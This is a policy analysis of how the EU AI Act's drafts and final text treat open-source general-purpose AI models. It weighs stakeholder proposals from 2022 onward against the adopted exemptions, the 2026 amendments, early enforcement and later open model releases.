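GitHub proposed to state explicitly that the Act would cover open-source AI once someone put it into service or supplied it as a high-risk system, whether or not they charged for it. Whoever built the high-risk system would be its provider. GitHub recognised that a careless exemption could give companies a "perverse incentive" to open-source systems just to avoid regulation, and these changes would have reduced that incentive. But GitHub also wanted the original developers to have no "duty to collaborate" with the new provider,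 although the committee had required them to hand over essential information on request. The new provider would have had to rely on whatever the developers had chosen to publish.

GitHub had its own stake in the Act's wording. It hosts code and models for 83 million developers, 22 million of them in Europe, and it asked lawmakers to confirm that this did not make it a "distributor", which would have duties under the Act. It also belongs to Microsoft, which sells AI services through its Azure cloud. GitHub argued that the Commission's proposal on AI liability was "adequate to address needs for general purpose AI models and components", an argument that would have spared closed developers as well. Its concern for researchers and volunteers may still have been sincere, and many of them published their work on GitHub. But the paper gives no example of a project delayed or abandoned because of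 the drafts.

### Duties for every general-purpose developer

Ten non-profit organisations asked the Parliament for the opposite on 25 October, in *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). They included Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), which campaign for rights online, and the Future of Life Institute. The ten organisations wanted general-purpose developers to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems before release, including those on logging and human oversight that France had left out. The duties would apply "regardless of the means" by which a system reached the companies that build on it, which would rule out an open-source exemption.

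The organisations argued that correcting a flaw once, in the model itself, would be better than asking hundreds of companies to correct it separately. Developers may build several hundred applications on one model, such as chatbots, translation tools and decision assistants, and the organisations wrote that any failure in the model "will be present in the downstream uses".

The organisations added that those companies usually could not correct it, because most have no control over the model and do not know why its developer designed it as it did. They thought few would be able to make sense of so much data even if they had control. The companies would keep the duties that depend on a particular use, such as arranging human oversight and testing the finished product.

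Products built on the same model can easily share its defects, and a small company may not notice them. But the claim that every flaw passes on to these products is too strong. A company can sometimes reduce a bias by fine-tuning or block harmful output with a filter, and some flaws do not matter in some products. For example, a model's tendency to produce extremist slogans is unlikely to affect a tool that sorts invoices.

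Their evidence of harm is more concrete than the industry associations' predictions. They cited cases in which models had spread extremist content, encouraged self-harm, shown bias against Muslims and revealed personal data. Three of the four cases involved GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API, and the fourth involved a chatbot from the South Korean company Scatter Lab. The cases show that general-purpose models can cause harm, but not that the proposed duties would have prevented it, and they provide little evidence about open releases.

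Engler had argued that a company that downloads a model can examine it, unlike an API customer, and so can take full responsibility for it. The organisations' point about capacity is a reply to this. A small recruitment firm that downloads a model's billions of parameters gains the legal freedom to examine them, but not the staff or hardware to do so.

The organisations were less careful about who develops these models. They named BLOOM and Stable Diffusion, two prominent open releases, among their examples of general-purpose systems, and then wrote that there were "only a handful of providers", all very well-resourced, with huge computing power and the world's best researchers. This describes OpenAI or Google. It fits BLOOM only in that its creators had expertise and the use of a public supercomputer. A grant of computing time pays for training a model once, but not for lawyers or for people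 to monitor the model for years after the research project ends.

The organisations wanted to divide responsibility according to each party's "level of control, resources and capabilities", a principle that could justify treating BLOOM differently. BLOOM's developers had the most control over the training data and could document it better than anyone else, but they had much less control over copies that other people had downloaded. They could therefore be required to provide documentation and pre-release testing, with lighter duties to monitor use. The organisations instead asked for the same requirements for every developer of general-purpose AI.

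They spoke for people whom AI systems might harm, and they would not have borne the costs of compliance themselves. Their positions varied more than the joint letter suggests. The Future of Life Institute had funded the September paper in which Engler and Renda recommended a full exemption for open-source releases. The funding does not mean the institute agreed with the recommendation, but it does show that being concerned about advanced AI did not predetermine a position on open source.

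### An exemption in return for information

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the open-source browser Firefox, tried to combine the two concerns in its November 2022 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It thought neither a model's original developer nor the company that adapts it could meet all the requirements alone, and it used a hypothetical recruitment case to explain why.

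Mozilla gave an example of a use it considered high-risk. Company A wants to summarise job applicants' writing samples with software, so it takes a general-purpose language model that company B offers through an API and fine-tunes it on samples and summaries from earlier applicants. Company A cannot document the model's design or the data B used for the original training, and B may regard both as trade secrets. Company B does not know how A will use the summaries, so it cannot test for that use or design suitable human oversight. It also cannot check the fine-tuning data, which only A has.

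Mozilla proposed that Company B meet every requirement it could, undergo a conformity assessment and give Company A the information it needed to meet the rest. Company A would test the system in realistic conditions and make sure that people supervised it during recruitment. The example shows why the whole burden should not fall on one company. However, the system may not be high-risk under the Council's general approach, which exempted AI output that is "purely accessory" to a decision. Company A could have argued that a summary only helps a recruiter who still reads the samples.

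Mozilla proposed exempting open-source releases if the developer did not offer the model as a commercial service and "the information necessary for compliance" was available to downstream companies. A company that adapted the model for a high-risk use would then become its provider. If B had published its model on these terms, A would have had more duties than in the API case, but it could also have run its own tests on the model and used B's records to complete its documentation.

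Mozilla's account of the existing drafts was less reliable than its example. It warned that the Czech texts and the legal affairs committee's opinion would make open-source publishers responsible for "all provider obligations". It did not mention the committee's exemption in Article 2(4a), although the unclear wording of Article 23a gave some grounds for worry. Mozilla also complained that the Council let general-purpose developers avoid responsibility by "simply excluding" high-risk uses in their instructions, but if that was enough, open-source publishers could have done the same. Engler and Leon Smith disagreed about this clause, which is good evidence that the Council had drafted it badly but does not show how an authority would have applied it.

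In January 2023, Open Future compared the Commission's, Council's and committee's texts and found none of them satisfactory. It thought the Commission and Council had ignored the risk of discouraging open-source development, and that the committee had not convincingly balanced this risk against the need for oversight. The Council's exemptions might have covered some releases under Open RAIL licences, which let people share and change a model but forbid certain uses. Open Future questioned whether developers could enforce these restrictions and on what legal basis.

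Open Future preferred Mozilla's approach, under which developers would meet a "clearly defined set of transparency obligations" at release. Open Future's Tarkowski had asked Engler which features of open-source development could replace regulation. The group's partial answer was transparency, provided that the law required it rather than assumed it. Open Future advocates openness, so it had an interest in a rule that rewarded openness, but it asked open-source developers to accept more than GitHub had offered.

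The proposal would have met many of GitHub's concerns. A developer could have published the information once, without having to answer requests from every company that used the model or monitor what they did with it. However, GitHub had opposed any duty to collaborate, and under Mozilla's condition, developers who published too little would have lost the exemption. A volunteer project with poor records could have faced the same duties as a large company. BSA would have gained almost nothing, because the rules would still have covered commercial services.

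Under the proposal, the civil society organisations would have got the documentation they wanted, but not the duty on developers to fix problems at the source. A developer could have published a biased model, documented the bias thoroughly, and still been exempt. In recruitment, company A would have had a reason to reject that model, because A would have been responsible for the finished system. That would have protected applicants only if A had the skill to understand the records and test for the bias. For uses outside the high-risk list, neither the developer nor the company using the model would have had to correct it.

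Mozilla did not define which information was necessary, so the burden on developers was unclear. Instructions and test results are fairly easy to publish. Training data can contain personal information or copyrighted text that a developer may not be free to republish, so developers might have had to describe its sources instead. Open Future assumed that developers already had the information downstream companies would need. That is reasonable for a team that trained its own model and kept good records, but a developer who fine-tunes someone else's model can pass on only what the original developer disclosed about it.

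## What the final law and later open releases show

The Council's 2022 text never took effect, so nobody can observe whether it would have deterred developers from releasing open models. Later events still provide evidence on some other claims from 2022, such as Engler's forecast that companies would publish fewer models, and they show which of the competing proposals lawmakers accepted.

### From the 2022 critique to the 2023 compromise

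In June 2023 the Parliament adopted its own position, with duties for developers of "foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models. According to Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), this text prompted a joint paper on 26 July from GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons, Open Future and LAION, a non-profit that releases datasets and models. The full paper, also available from EleutherAI under the same title, links to Engler's post in its introduction and objects that the Council, too, had applied many high-risk requirements to open-source projects.

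The six organisations gave more practical detail than GitHub had in 2022. The Parliament, like the Council, wanted providers to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal entity that could take on that duty. The Parliament also wanted developers to measure the resources they used, but volunteers on a borrowed computing cluster can't do this accurately because only the cluster's operator has the figures. These examples show that some duties would have been hard to meet, though not that anyone would have stopped releasing models. The organisations accepted that all foundation models needed adequate documentation.

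By December the Council of the EU was reconsidering, and in a note it asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk and for open-source systems that were not high-risk. The European Commission's compromise text contained such an exemption but kept a duty to publish a summary of the training content. A duty to have a copyright policy was still in square brackets, meaning negotiators had not settled it. An older paragraph, marked for deletion, would have exempted open models from both duties.

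Creative Commons (2023) called the resulting deal promising and partly "consistent with our advocacy". Open Future was less happy. Its *A Frankenstein-like approach* suggested that lawmakers now regarded publishing a model without its other ingredients as mere "open washing". The critics had won much of what they wanted, but it is hard to tell how much their arguments mattered, because France and Germany had their own reason to favour lighter rules. Fortune (2023) reported that they feared heavy regulation would kill off European competitors.

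### Open systems and open models in the adopted Act

The adopted Act has separate exemptions for AI systems and for the models inside them. Article 2(12), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts open-source systems unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50. An open-source CV-ranking tool is therefore not exempt. An open-source chatbot escapes most of the Act, but it would have had few duties anyway. The law firm Orrick calls the exception "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024).

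This is close to what GitHub proposed in 2022, and narrower than the exemption that the Parliament's legal affairs committee wanted.

Lawmakers also adopted GitHub's distinction between a model and a working system, but they still regulated models. *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 53(2) removes the first two duties for open-source models, and Article 54(6) exempts their non-EU developers from appointing a representative in the EU. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information.

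The other two duties remain because, according to Recital 104, an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how it respected copyright. A copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rightholders' decisions to exclude their works from data mining.

The model exemption most resembles Mozilla's proposal to exempt open-source releases in return for information. But Mozilla wanted developers to publish whatever a downstream company needed to comply with the Act, and Article 53(2) requires less. The training summary only partly addresses Bender's objection that only developers can document the data properly. Negotiators described the summary in the European Commission's compromise text as a narrative account that lists the main data collections, "instead of technically detailed". A recruitment company could learn from the summary that a model's developers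 had used a certain web archive, but probably not how they had checked it for bias.

The Act's exemptions for open models do not cover those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Their developers must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. The reasoning is that publishing weights makes a model more transparent, which is a reason to relax transparency duties, but it does not make a dangerous capability safer and can make safeguards easier to remove. This is the closest lawmakers came to the position of the civil society organisations that wanted duties on developers however they released their models, although those organisations wanted far heavier duties on every general-purpose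 developer. Engler had said he might accept a law aimed at the dangers of large models, and these rules are closer to that than the Council's draft was.

BLOOM, Engler's main example, would have been well below the threshold. Its developers trained its 176 billion parameters on about 366 billion tokens, or pieces of words. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, that took about 4 × 10^23 operations, one twenty-fifth of the threshold. If its licence qualified, a provider of BLOOM would need only to have the copyright policy, publish the training summary and cooperate with the authorities. The summary would have been easy to write, since the developers had already published a search engine for the training data. It would still be unclear who the provider was and whether it acted commercially, because the Act kept the Council's wording on commercial activity.

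### How the Commission reads the exemption

In July 2025, the European Commission explained the conditions in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law, but they settle several points that the 2022 drafts left vague.

To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission (2025) rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, demand a separate commercial licence for particular uses, or add conditions once a product has more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences add conditions for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Meta can't rely on the exemption even though it calls the models open source.

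The Commission accepts specific safety restrictions if they are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. Open RAIL licences such as BLOOM's might therefore qualify, but a developer would have to justify the restrictions.

The developer must also not monetise the model, which is a separate test from whether it is acting commercially. A company that publishes a model to attract customers is probably acting commercially, so the Act applies to it, but it can still qualify for the exemption if it does not charge for the model. It can also sell optional support or a premium version. It loses the exemption if users must buy support to get access, if businesses must pay while academics do not, or if the only copy is on a website that charges for access or shows paid advertising. Requiring users' personal data also counts as monetisation, unless the developer needs it strictly for security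 and gains nothing commercially.

The exemption is therefore fairly secure for a start-up that gives away a model and sells support for it, which was a doubtful case in 2022. The legal affairs committee would have ended the exemption as soon as the start-up sold technical support. The guidelines are also more favourable to large companies than Engler's critics might have liked, because a company's size does not matter unless its model has systemic risk.

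The rules also place little burden on people who adapt open models. The Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if they use more than a third as much computing power as it took to train the original, and it expects few to do so at present. Even then, they have to document only their own changes. This solves a problem with Mozilla's plan, under which someone who fine-tuned a poorly documented model could not have supplied the missing records.

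### The 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change Articles 2(12), 53 or 54, but its changes to other parts of the Act affect open-source developers.

The most important change for Engler's argument is the delay to the Act's high-risk rules. His fourth premise was that the Act would regulate high-risk uses of open models anyway. The rules for uses such as recruitment will now apply only from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028. Until then, nobody can check whether companies that build on open models can meet the requirements without more help from the models' developers.

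The amended Article 25(4) may require some of that help. The maker of a high-risk system and whoever supplies a model for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs, and the amendments added fines for breaking this rule. Free tools and components under open-source licences are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. On a literal reading, the developer of an open model would need an agreement with every company that built a high-risk system on it, although Article 53(2) frees the same developer from preparing documentation for those companies. A developer who posts weights online may not know which companies those are. An authority might decide that posting a model is not "supplying" it to anyone, but then the exemption for other open-source components would be largely unnecessary. GitHub had opposed this kind of duty to collaborate in 2022.

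The amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and extends to open-source systems through Article 2(12). It covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems that can easily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. When users get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and a recital gives open-source releases as an example. Bender had asked in 2022 what the Act would do about people who download an image generator and misuse it. For this kind of misuse, the Act now places duties on developers at release, which Engler had thought would achieve little.

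### Enforcement so far

The duties for models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that it can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July.

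Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that by November the office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies keep their strongest models closed, so these cases give little evidence of how strictly the Commission will apply the open-source conditions. Taking an open model off the market would also raise the problem of recalling published weights, which the Council did not solve in 2022.

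### Open releases since 2022

Engler expected large companies to publish fewer models as the technology became more profitable. He was right about the leading American laboratories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models, and customers can use them only through services run by these companies or their partners. OpenAI did publish the weights of two smaller language models, gpt-oss, in August 2025, its first such release since GPT-2 in 2019.

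Engler was wrong about companies in general, and gave too little weight to the commercial reasons they can evidently have for giving a model away. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use. The best open models of late 2026 are also Chinese, and are some months behind the strongest closed ones. The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) that the Paris company had published its model in late October. Amazon, which also sells the computing power that customers need to run such models, followed in December with Ergo.

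These releases also change who would bear the burden of regulation. In 2022 Engler and GitHub worried mainly about volunteers and research collaborations. The most capable open models now come from companies that can afford lawyers. These companies fit the civil society organisations' description of well-resourced developers better than BLOOM's developers did.

Mistral's release of Large 4 shows that a European company would still publish a very large model three months after enforcement began. Because Mistral released it under a different law, the release is not evidence that the Council's rules would have been harmless. The number of parameters is not enough to establish which duties applied, since many large models use only some of their parameters for each token and so need less computing power to train.

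Counting releases would not show whether the Act harmed open source AI either. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned in 2023 that the Act "risks chilling open source AI development", but lawmakers then added the exemptions. Over the same years, Chinese competition gave other companies a reason to publish, the cost of training a model of a given ability fell, and cheaper fine-tuning let many more people upload adapted versions. More releases might mean the law did no harm, or that these other changes outweighed its effect. Europe also has no separate count to compare with the rest of the world, because a model posted online is usually available everywhere.

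The exceptions, models whose developers exclude Europe, are the most direct evidence of deterrence. In July 2024 Axios reported that Meta would not release its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, but Axios reported that its concern was data protection law, and whether it could train models on European users' data, rather than the AI Act. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, withheld the multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies based there, though Europeans could still use products that contained them.

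The Chinese company Tencent also excluded the EU from the licence for its Hunyuan-Large language model in November 2024, and the licence gives no reason. Both cases support Engler's general point that legal uncertainty can make developers, even large companies with plenty of lawyers, hold back open models. Neither shows that the AI Act was the cause, and both companies decided before its duties for models applied.
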